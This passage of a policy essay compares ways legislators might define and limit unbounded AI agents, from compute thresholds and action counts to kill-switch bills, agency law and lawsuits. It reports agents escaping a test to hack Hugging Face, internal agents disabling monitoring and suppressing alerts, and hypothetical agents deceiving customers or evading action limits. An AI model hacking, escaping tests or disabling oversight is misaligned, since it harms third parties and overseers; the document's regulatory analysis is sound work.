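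Such a miss matters little in this bill, because the bill sets no prison term for building a system that meets the definition. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and require the department to prepare options for several prospects, including superintelligence. According to the text on congress.wiki, the program is meant to give Congress the empirical data and insights it needs to oversee AI. Developers would still have to take part and disclose material such as code, training data and model weights, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The site still listed the bill as in committee in April 2026, and the bill faces the same January deadline.

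### Abilities in place of limits

Apart from the reference to broad objectives, the three bills mostly define systems by what they are able to do, especially whether they could escape or overpower the people in charge. This makes sense because an ability is easier to prove than an ultimate goal. It also leaves out harmless programs that run forever, such as thermostats and web crawlers, which were hard to exclude under the sample clause.

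The table applies the texts, read literally, to some of the systems discussed earlier.

| System | EU AI Act | UK draft | Sanders and Casar bill | Hawley and Blumenthal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's agent with the bank login | An AI system, high-risk only for certain uses | Not superintelligent, but has the skill of acquiring money | Not superintelligent, but able to deceive people | Not covered |
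| Trading program that learned its rule from data | An AI system, probably with few duties | Not superintelligent, but may have the skill of acquiring money | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Perhaps excluded as research | Probably not superintelligent, but has the skill of hacking | Covered at least by the hacking characteristic | Not covered, since their tasks were narrow |
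| Group of limited agents that runs a business | Each agent is an AI system, and the group may be one too | Depends on whether the group is one system | Depends on whether the group is one system | Not covered unless the group is one system with all three characteristics |

If the shop's owner replaced the agent's bank login with a $500 prepaid card, no entry in the agent's row would change. The card is the easiest precaution for an ordinary business to take, but it makes no difference under any of these definitions. The law treats a carefully limited agent as the same system as one with access to the whole bank account. Rules about abilities place the burden on the companies that train models, which is reasonable if the danger is superintelligence, but they do little about a moderately capable agent with far too much access.

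The choice also means that most present systems fall far short of the main definitions. To act in time, the two criminal bills have to ban precursors, which raises the same problems of scope, now with heavy sentences for violations. The ability to make money or deceive people is useful evidence of danger in a system that is close to overpowering a government, but it does not show danger on its own, since a good salesperson has it too.

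Evidence of ability also goes out of date quickly, as the results on Zero Energy showed. A developer on trial for training a model in the spring might face results from a test first built that autumn. The British draft deals with this fairly by requiring the court to consider how far the developer could have foreseen the risk from the information available to it. But the draft's main definition still requires a judgment about whether a system could defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Those bodies would be the best witnesses, but they have strong reasons not to describe their weaknesses in open court.

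## Measurable stand-ins for unboundedness

No instrument can measure whether an agent lacks limits. Legislatures deal with similar problems elsewhere by regulating something measurable instead. To reduce impaired driving, for example, most countries limit blood alcohol because a police officer can measure it in minutes. Although some people drive badly below the limit and a few drive tolerably above it, the limit is useful because it usually matches impairment closely enough and the reading is hard to dispute.

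A stand-in for unboundedness needs the same qualities. People must be able to measure it, it should rise and fall with the danger, it has to last for a few years, and developers shouldn't be able to lower the number while keeping the danger. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, a state department must review the law's definitions every year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the review must consider, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These factors all concern measurement. The review addresses how well the definitions track the danger only through a general instruction to keep them at the frontier of AI development.

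### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, applies this rule of thumb to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and gets about 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

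That model falls between two legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 applies only above 10²⁶, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. Researchers at MIRI drafted an international agreement in 2025 that would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.

The law firm Davis Polk (2025) describes SB 53's compute threshold as a proxy for a model's sophistication and therefore its risk. This assumes that compute predicts ability and that ability predicts risk. The first assumption worked well while developers built similar models and mainly made them larger. The second is weaker. Using compute as a stand-in for unboundedness would also require inferring an absence of limits from risk, which fails in ordinary cases because the same model can run a bounded agent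 or an unbounded one.

Osogami explains the reasoning for a compute threshold more exactly. If experience shows that models trained with up to 10²⁴ operations pose very little risk, a regulator might accept models trained with up to ten times as many, assuming that a modest increase in compute adds only modest risk, whatever else the developer changes. That assumption fails if someone finds a way to get the same abilities from much less compute. Osogami also considers the usual thresholds arbitrary, but grants that for risks as extreme as human extinction, nobody yet has a better method of evaluation.

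Compute is very easy to measure. A developer has to plan a large training run months ahead, so it knows early whether the run will cross the threshold, and an outsider can make a rough estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran. SB 53 also closes an obvious loophole by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. But its definition doesn't mention the compute a large model uses to write training text for a smaller one. A developer could use that method to produce a capable small model that stays under the threshold.

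The main weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that it soon becomes outdated. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that such a threshold will eventually miss powerful models trained efficiently while still covering older, inefficient ones. It assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, a figure from work on image recognition in the 2010s. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about four and a half years, or in about two years if efficiency instead triples every year.

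### Anthropic's disclosure

In March 2025, according to Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger. Growth in compute has since mattered less than that statement suggested. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The company clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026).

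The disclosure doesn't put Anthropic outside SB 53. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts to train a single model above the threshold, and a reply to the post notes that the largest Claude models may well have crossed it. But a new company whose models only matched the smaller Claude models would be outside the law. The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, which may require further legislation.

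The news is worse, according to the LessWrong post, for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and better methods have since cut the requirement to a third, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. These figures are guesses, but if they are right, the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ is a hundred times lower than the amount needed. That margin would last about four years if efficiency tripled annually. The draft also restricts some AI research, which could make the margin last longer.

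### Pretraining loss

A stand-in closer to ability might go out of date more slowly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies compare models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unfamiliar text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Researchers also express this measurement as "loss", and a lower loss means better predictions. Unlike a count of operations, the loss falls when a developer finds a more efficient method, so a limit on it would not automatically loosen as methods improved.

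Kaplan's objection is that the measurement comes too early. Companies apply reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the loss doesn't register what a model gains from it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
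| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. A regulator worried about unbounded systems needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound.

A limit on loss could also change how companies train. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that companies would respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so an outsider can compare the shapes of two companies' loss curves but not their heights. A limit on loss would therefore do badly on California's test of external verifiability.

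Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger but are harder to obtain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. This difficulty helps explain why legislatures still prefer to count operations.

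### Computation at the time of use

A model can also become more capable after training ends, if its user lets it compute for longer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and a checking program can recognize a correct answer. With twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, although the training compute hasn't changed.

Osogami gives several reasons why adding up the computation at the time of use doesn't fix this. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with this kind of computation than with training compute, and the relation varies with the task and the model. Ten people who don't know of each other could run the same agent on the same problem, which would give it ten chances to find a harmful shortcut. It is also unclear when one run ends, because an agent can store its results for another agent to use a month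 later.

The last problem concerns agents that keep learning. Such an agent might search for hours to find a good series of steps, then adjust its own model so that it can produce the whole series at once. Its later runs would need very little computation, so a regulator who measured only those runs would wrongly conclude that the agent was weak.

### The rule against long-term planning agents

Cohen and colleagues combine a stand-in for a system's ability with a condition on the type of system. They expect tests to miss the danger, so their rule against sufficiently capable long-term planning agents depends on how developers built the system.

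Under the rule, the regulator first asks whether the system is a long-term planning agent. If it is, the regulator asks whether the developers trained it with enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities. A system that meets both conditions is illegal even if it has never misbehaved. Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production, so that a government could identify a prohibited agent in advance.

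The word "might" makes the resources test cautious, because the regulator only has to show that an agent built with those resources could deceive people or escape, not that a particular agent can. But as Osogami points out, the proposal doesn't specify how much is enough, and training compute is the only concrete criterion it suggests. The second part of the rule therefore becomes outdated in the same way as SB 53. Each improvement in training methods lowers the minimum compute needed to build a dangerous planner, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold.

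The first part fits the danger better than compute alone, because it excludes a large model that only answers questions. It is also easier to check than an agent's goals, since a developer's records could show whether it rewarded the system for results ten minutes later or ten months later. But a developer could train a model only on short tasks and then run it in a loop, where it reads its own notes each morning and continues. The training records would then show a short horizon even if the system was carrying out a year-long plan.

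### Counting an agent's actions

Osogami would regulate agents by how far they operate on their own, regardless of how their developers built them. Osogami argues that people can remove obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a weapon, from an agent's options, so that each remaining action is harmless in normal circumstances. Taking two or three of these actions in a row is not much more dangerous, but nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions, chosen by the agent to serve a goal, is safe.

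The simplest version of the proposal limits how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person. It allows T actions if there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions has *very* low risk. That evidence shows only that sequences of T actions have *low* risk, so the regulator must collect evidence that they also have very low risk before allowing T + 1. If the two risk thresholds were the same, each approved length would justify the next, and the rule would allow sequences of any length.

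The result depends on what counts as an action. Suppose in one afternoon the shop's agent produces 3,000 tokens of reasoning, looks up six competitors' prices, changes four of its own and emails two suppliers. The sequence has 3,012 actions if each token counts as one, 12 if only tool uses count, and 6 if only actions that change something outside the agent count. Osogami would leave out tokens and internal steps, but would let developers define the measure for each type of agent and explain it to the regulator. Developers would also submit a list of permitted actions, the longest sequence the agent may take before a person steps in, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

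For several agents that work together, Osogami replaces the sequence with a tree or a graph. If one agent takes ten actions and passes its results to two others, which take ten each, the three form a tree of 30 actions, and the limit applies to the total. This covers the business that runs on weekly rounds of limited agents, which the sample clause could easily miss. But whoever counts the actions has to know how the agents are linked. Anyone who counted the actions of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 without knowing about their message board would have recorded about 1,200 separate sequences. Osogami acknowledges having no solution for agents that collaborate by chance.

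The number of actions an agent takes is easy to measure, because a harness can log every tool call. Unlike measures of low impact, it doesn't require an estimate of the state of the world. Cheaper training methods also don't make the measure outdated, because they don't change how many actions an agent takes.

Evasion is a bigger problem, because an agent that can run programs could write a short script that sends ten thousand emails, and running the script is one action. Osogami answers that an agent is not ready for use if its list of actions is so open-ended that nobody can make each one safe. This would exclude any coding agent with a command line, which is a far larger restriction than a limit on length. A company could also reset the count by having an employee approve each batch of actions without reading it.

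The turn counts in E-Commerce Bench suggest that a limit on the length of action sequences would restrict less efficient agents most. An agent that does more with each action gets more done before a person checks its work. Evidence from shorter sequences is also incomplete because, as Osogami notes, an agent could behave well until a set date. Its first thousand harmless actions would then not be evidence that the next one is harmless.

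Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut itself down when it reaches the limit. The limit would be a bound only if the developer put the counter in the harness instead.

### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph propose measuring a system's disposition to act as an agent separately from its intelligence. They argue that the usual tests mix the two, since an agent can fail a long task because it gave up or because it wasn't intelligent enough. They divide agency into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences from task to task, whatever the task requires. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it keeps adapting its approach when something blocks it.

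The measurement would use a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers representing the model's internal activity at one moment. Researchers would train the probe on examples until its reading rose with, say, persistence. To control persistence, the software would change those numbers from *h* to *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction associated with persistence and *α* sets the size of the change. A second probe would measure the result, and a controller would adjust *α* until the reading matched a slider set between −1 and 1. Earlier research used this method to read and change a chatbot's estimates of its user's age and education.

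A regulator could then set a maximum for each use. Boddy and Joseph suggest low rigidity and independence for agents in critical infrastructure, but high persistence so that they remain reliable. They also propose an overall ceiling for all developers, and insurance premiums that rise with the measured levels.

The probes would be harder for an agent to fool than a behavioral test, because it would find it harder to fake its internal activity than its answers. But the probes remain unproven, and a regulator would need access to the model's internals, which companies guard closely. Every new model would also need new probes.

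The readings could miss persistence that comes from outside the model. Suppose the slider makes the shop's agent give up easily, and the owner adds code that restarts it with the words "keep going" whenever it stops. The reading stays low, but the system as a whole never gives up. The three dimensions also don't record a spending limit.

### Autonomy levels

Regulators already have a scale for autonomy in cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving systems from 0 to 5. At level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly, and at level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 car can drive without a driver only under set conditions, such as in one city in good weather. A level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

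Several researchers have borrowed the idea for AI agents. In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels, defined by what is left for the user to do. The user is an operator who directs every step at the lowest level, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and, at the highest level, only an observer. A developer can choose the level separately from the model's abilities, so a very capable model could still work at the lowest level.

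This scale is easy to understand and should stay current for a long time, since it doesn't depend on any technique. It is less reliable as a measurement, because an owner who approves payments without reading them counts as an approver but is really an observer. It also loses a useful feature of the original scale for cars, which separates level 4 from level 5 by whether the car's operating area has a limit. The five user roles describe only supervision, so the agent that adjusts forty prices unsupervised for a year would get the same top grade as one with the bank login.

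Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions come closer to capturing that difference. They grade autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately, so each agent has a profile instead of one score. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change and on whether it acts in a simulation, through software and other people, or directly on physical things. The agent with forty prices would have high autonomy and low efficacy. If the owner swapped the bank login for a $500 card, the efficacy grade of the shop's main agent should fall, so this is one of the few stand-ins that could reflect the owner's easiest precaution. The grades depend on judgment, though, so two experts might place the same agent one level apart.

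### Aguirre's three-part test

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a stricter combination in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre considers systems dangerous when they are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. A system with only one or two of these properties can be very useful and remain under control. AlphaFold, for example, is outstanding at one scientific problem but does nothing else and takes no actions. Under Aguirre's proposal, rules would become stricter as a system gained more of the three properties.

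The test explains well why people worry about some systems and not others, and a thermostat or a trading program clearly fails it. But a system that falls just short on one property is exempt from the strictest rules, however high it scores on the others. For example, a company could sell a planner that takes no actions and a separate program that carries out plans, and leave customers to connect them. The test also doesn't define "high" with a number. Aguirre therefore adds firm compute limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. The second limit is roughly the combined speed of a hundred thousand of the leading AI chips of that time, so it would restrict data centers but hardly ever a single agent.

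### Three systems compared

The stand-ins give very different results for three invented systems. In the first, a small model with 8 billion parameters runs a shop for three weeks with nobody watching, taking one action a minute, or about 30,000 in total. The second is a large model with a trillion parameters that only answers questions. The third is a team of 300 agents built on a medium-sized model with 70 billion parameters. Each agent takes 50 actions, passes on its results and shuts down, so the team takes 15,000 actions in total.

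If the small and medium models were each trained on 15 trillion tokens and the large one on 30 trillion, the rule of thumb gives about 7 × 10²³ operations for the small model, 6 × 10²⁴ for the medium and 2 × 10²⁶ for the large. The table assumes a limit of 1,000 actions without a person involved.

| Stand-in | Small model, three weeks alone | Large model that only answers | Team of short-lived agents |
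|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (MIRI draft) | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| 10²⁵ operations (EU) | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| 10²⁶ operations (California, New York) | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Planning-agent rule | Probably missed, too few resources | Missed, unless somebody builds a planner from it | Probably missed, each agent plans only briefly |
| 1,000 actions for each agent | Caught | Missed | Missed |
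| 1,000 linked actions | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Probes for agency | Probably caught | Probably missed | Probably missed |
| Autonomy level | Caught | Missed | Caught if nobody approves the handovers |
| Aguirre's test | Missed, only autonomous | Missed, not autonomous | Missed, unless the team together is highly capable |

The existing laws cover only the large model, which takes no actions. There is some sense in this, because somebody could put that model into an agent's scaffold in an afternoon, and it would then be the most dangerous of the three systems. Compute measures what a model might be able to do if someone else built on it. It is close to the fourth sense of "unbounded", about abilities with no known upper limit, and has little to do with the other three senses.

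The limit on linked actions and the autonomy levels catch both systems that act on their own. They would also catch the agent with forty prices, which could make thousands of harmless changes in a year. Under Osogami's scheme, a regulator could grant that agent a much longer sequence because its list of actions is so narrow. The best evidence for that agent would be the proof that no price can leave its range.

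### Thresholds as filters

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that most of these complaints are based on unrealistic expectations. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and should not be the only basis for deciding what a developer has to do about them. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork and an evaluation, so the filter can be crude as long as it is easy to apply and regulators examine the models carefully afterwards. Osogami partly agrees, and wants to keep training compute as one component of a wider system.

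The reply suits the EU's law better than California's. The AI Act's threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A provider can argue that its model lacks them, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so the filter's mistakes can be corrected in both directions. Under SB 53, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The Department of Technology can recommend a better definition, but only the legislature can adopt one. The department's first review is due by January 1, 2027.

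The reply also works only when a filter catches too much, because the later examination corrects that mistake but nobody examines a system the filter missed. In the table, the missed systems are the small model running alone and, under current laws, the team of agents. A regulator could add a second filter, so that a system qualifies for examination if it exceeds either a compute threshold or a limit on unattended actions.

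The second filter would select far more systems than the first. Only a few companies train models above 10²⁵ operations, but any business can leave an agent running over a weekend. If a million businesses did so and each examination took an inspector one day, the regulator would need about 4,500 inspectors to finish in a year. A more practical approach would be to examine the harnesses that suppliers sell and require each one to stop after a set number of actions until a person decides whether to continue. Customers could still avoid this check by writing their own harness or hiring someone to click "continue".

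## Laws that work without defining the unbounded agent

A rule that requires a harness to stop after a set number of actions applies whether or not the agent is unbounded. More broadly, lawmakers can avoid defining the term by requiring specific limits, making developers justify an upper limit before they build or release a system, or making somebody pay after an agent does harm. They still have to decide whom each rule covers and how much limitation is enough.

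### Requiring specific limits

A statute could require every agent to have a budget, an expiry date, a list of permitted actions, a log and an off switch. An inspector could check for all five without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. So far, American bills have concentrated on the off switch and the log.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, which a company would have to obey even while appealing.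 Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

The bill uses financial thresholds to set its scope. It covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, and a company if it offers such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An accountant can check these thresholds without deciding whether a language model has goals.

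A threshold set in dollars goes out of date even faster than one set in operations. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer with $100 million gets 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If the rent falls to $1, the same money buys twice as many operations, so the developer can train a larger model without exceeding the threshold, even if training methods haven't improved. Under the revenue test, a laboratory could spend $2 billion on a model, sell nothing and remain outside the law.

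The bill addresses this by having the Secretary update both definitions every year, considering the systems' capabilities and the burden on small businesses. That is much quicker than waiting for a legislature, but the Secretary then has to decide which systems are worth covering.

The part of the bill that decides when the government can step in also refers to goals. One trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. If the kitchenware shop's agent sends ten thousand false emails to raise profit, a court would have to decide whether the agent had an unintended goal or used unacceptable means to reach the intended one. The bill's examples are easier to apply, since investigators can observe whether a system has disabled a monitor or obtained its own weights. A drafter could keep those examples and drop the general definition.

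The triggers also exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Lieu cited the OpenAI incident as a reason for the bill, but OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test at the time. The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's turned out not to be, but sets no such condition for other structured testing. The bill's printed text is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain why the exclusion could cover it.

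Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9. The bill would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding every agent on an organization's network, verifying who built it, monitoring it and revoking its access. Sabin reports that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

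The demand for tamper-proof logs is well founded. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI found in the autumn that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

An accurate inventory can still mislead if it lists 300 short-lived agents separately without showing that together they run one business. The monitoring standards would help detect agents acting outside their "approved limits" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). But the shop's owner could approve anything that raises profit, and the agent would then never exceed its limits. Organizations would therefore also need guidance on which limits to approve.

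### Making the developer justify a limit first

An American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has found it safe and effective, and the company must supply the evidence. An aircraft manufacturer must show that a design meets safety standards before airlines can carry passengers in it. ControlAI's plan would similarly make AI developers justify an upper limit on their systems' capabilities.

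Approval at release would have come too late to prevent the July incidents, which happened during testing. Drug law requires permission earlier, before the first trial on people, and early trials usually involve few volunteers and low doses. An AI regulator could similarly approve the test environment before testing and the system before release. Its inspectors would have to attack the environment themselves, since a developer's engineers can be honestly mistaken about its security.

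Aviation regulators accept a limit that nobody could establish by testing alone. For a large airliner, a failure that would destroy the plane should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. If three independent systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the plane crashes only if all three fail, the risk of a crash in that hour is one in a billion.

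This reasoning assumes that the failures are independent and that the parts are not looking for ways to fail. OpenAI's agents violated both assumptions when they searched for flaws and shared what they found. An AI regulator would therefore need other kinds of evidence, and would have to say when each approval lapses:

| Evidence | What it could justify | What should end the approval |
|---|---|---|
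| Proof about a harness, as with the forty prices | A limit on actions that go through the harness, whatever the model | Any change to the harness, or a flaw in the computer that runs it |
| Years of heavy use and attempted misuse | A limit on an old model with its existing tools | New tools or a new scaffold |
| Failed attempts by outside experts with large budgets and the safeguards off | A limit on the model's abilities, with a margin for better methods | A fixed date, or a method that gets more out of the model |
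| Failed attacks on the controls by an outside team | A limit on what the model can do while the controls are in place | A more capable model or a changed setting |

Critics can fairly object that such a rule would ban general models in practice, since nobody has yet justified an upper limit for the most capable ones. A regulator could avoid this by following drug law more closely and weighing risks against benefits, as the Food and Drug Administration does when it approves some cancer drugs that can kill patients. But the regulator would then no longer require a limit low enough to rule out catastrophe.

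Another option is to approve deployments instead of models. A general model could then run behind the harness with forty prices. This would allow many commercial uses, but not the general assistants and coding agents that companies most want to sell. The charge is therefore right about the leading models in their most useful forms, but not about older models or tightly limited uses. A legislature that wants to stop the leading models could say so openly instead of setting a test it expects them to fail.

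Bills in Congress would require less than this. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would mandate secure testing of advanced models before deployment, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that under the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, licensed outside organizations would audit large developers' compliance with transparency rules. Such an auditor could confirm that a company's published report on a model was honest even if nobody knew the model's limits.

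The government has also restricted models without a general test. Rep. Ted Lieu noted in his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) that the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. This approach lets officials act quickly, but developers can't prepare evidence for an unpublished standard.

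### Authority and loyalty

Agency law has dealt with open-ended instructions for centuries. It applies when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under their control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't mention fraud, but it may still carry implicit limits. A human employee given the same instruction would have no authority to defraud customers, because no reasonable employee would think the employer had agreed to it.

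An agent's authority can therefore be limited even when its goal is not. A court would ask what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted, without deciding whether $1 million was a bounded target. KQED applied the same idea to OpenAI's agents: "The models were told to hack. They were not told to leave the building". Outsiders also get some protection, because a business that makes its agent appear to have authority can be bound by a contract the agent was never supposed to make.

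The principal also needs ways to keep the agent within its authority. Employers do this with pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on AI agents because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act at great speed and scale. For example, an agent could send all ten thousand false emails before the shop's owner finished reading the first.

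Desai and Riedl respond that the law need not treat software like an employee. They use agency law as a list of harms and look for engineering that prevents them. Much of that engineering already exists, because online commerce runs on other people's servers, which can refuse a request.

This describes ordinary purchases well, and it means that banks and suppliers already impose many of the bounds a statute might demand. It is less reassuring about agents that can hack. Hugging Face's servers were supposed to keep strangers out, but OpenAI's agents got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Desai and Riedl also find that computer science lacks one part of agency law, the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the principal's interests ahead of its own or anyone else's. They propose that developers train agents to be loyal.

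Warner's AI AGENT Act, now S. 5051 before the Senate Commerce Committee, would make loyalty a legal duty. The June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would give people the right to use a "custodial user agent" on platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. An agent qualifies only if the user has authorized it in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner" and its provider has registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

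The draft defines a limited agent and offers it access, whereas the usual approach is to define an unlimited agent and ban it. A provider that wants access must show that its agent qualifies, so prosecutors don't have to prove that an agent lacks limits. But the draft doesn't specify how narrow a "scope-limited" authorization must be. Permission to manage all of a person's shopping has a scope, though a very wide one. The FTC could set narrower terms for particular kinds of business.

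The draft's duties include following the user's directions and reasonable expectations, taking the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keeping real-time records. Users can't waive these duties by clicking "accept". An agent may not pass its authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" without the user's specific permission. If "operated by another entity" applies to the whole list, an agent could hand over work to other agents run by its own provider without that permission. A group of limited agents could then together do something the user never approved for any of them.

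Records are also limited because developers cannot yet give a reliable account of why an agent did something, as Goodman (2026) points out in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. If an agent books an expensive hotel, it may be hard to tell an honest mistake about the user's taste from a choice that benefits the provider. Goodman adds that a premature legal requirement can still be useful if institutions are strong enough to push the technology forward.

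Loyalty mainly protects the user. An agent might be loyal to the kitchenware shop and still ruin the shop across the street with false stories. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also does not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority.

### Suing after the harm

Liability law has the least need to define an agent, because it can begin with the harm and work back to the people responsible. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Boone reports that the suit calls the company a public nuisance, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled people about their safety. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of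 unfair competition and wants civil penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares, such as the use of a clean river. The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI's agents were unbounded. For the deception claim, it can compare the company's promises with its conduct. But if the state wins, the judge will have to decide which safeguards OpenAI must adopt, and "adequate limits" would be too vague for a court order.

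The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when creators are "liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports doubts from legal experts about whether existing law can support such lawsuits. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether to blame the company that built the model or the business that used it. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Humanoid Liability.

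Stanciuc describes two proposals in Congress that would fill the gap differently. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer could be liable for not reasonably restricting its models' ability to hack, so a court would have to decide which restrictions are reasonable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. A court applying Trahan's rule would not need to decide whether the limits were adequate, but it would still have to decide what the agent caused. That would be easy if the agent had stolen a database, but hard if a neighboring shop closed eight months after the agent cut prices.

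A broad definition also does less damage in a liability law than in a criminal ban. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would treat AI systems as products. It defines them as software that uses algorithms or machine learning to make or assist in decisions, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). That might include a smart thermostat, but its maker would owe nothing unless the thermostat hurt somebody, whereas a criminal ban with the same definition might outlaw the thermostat itself.

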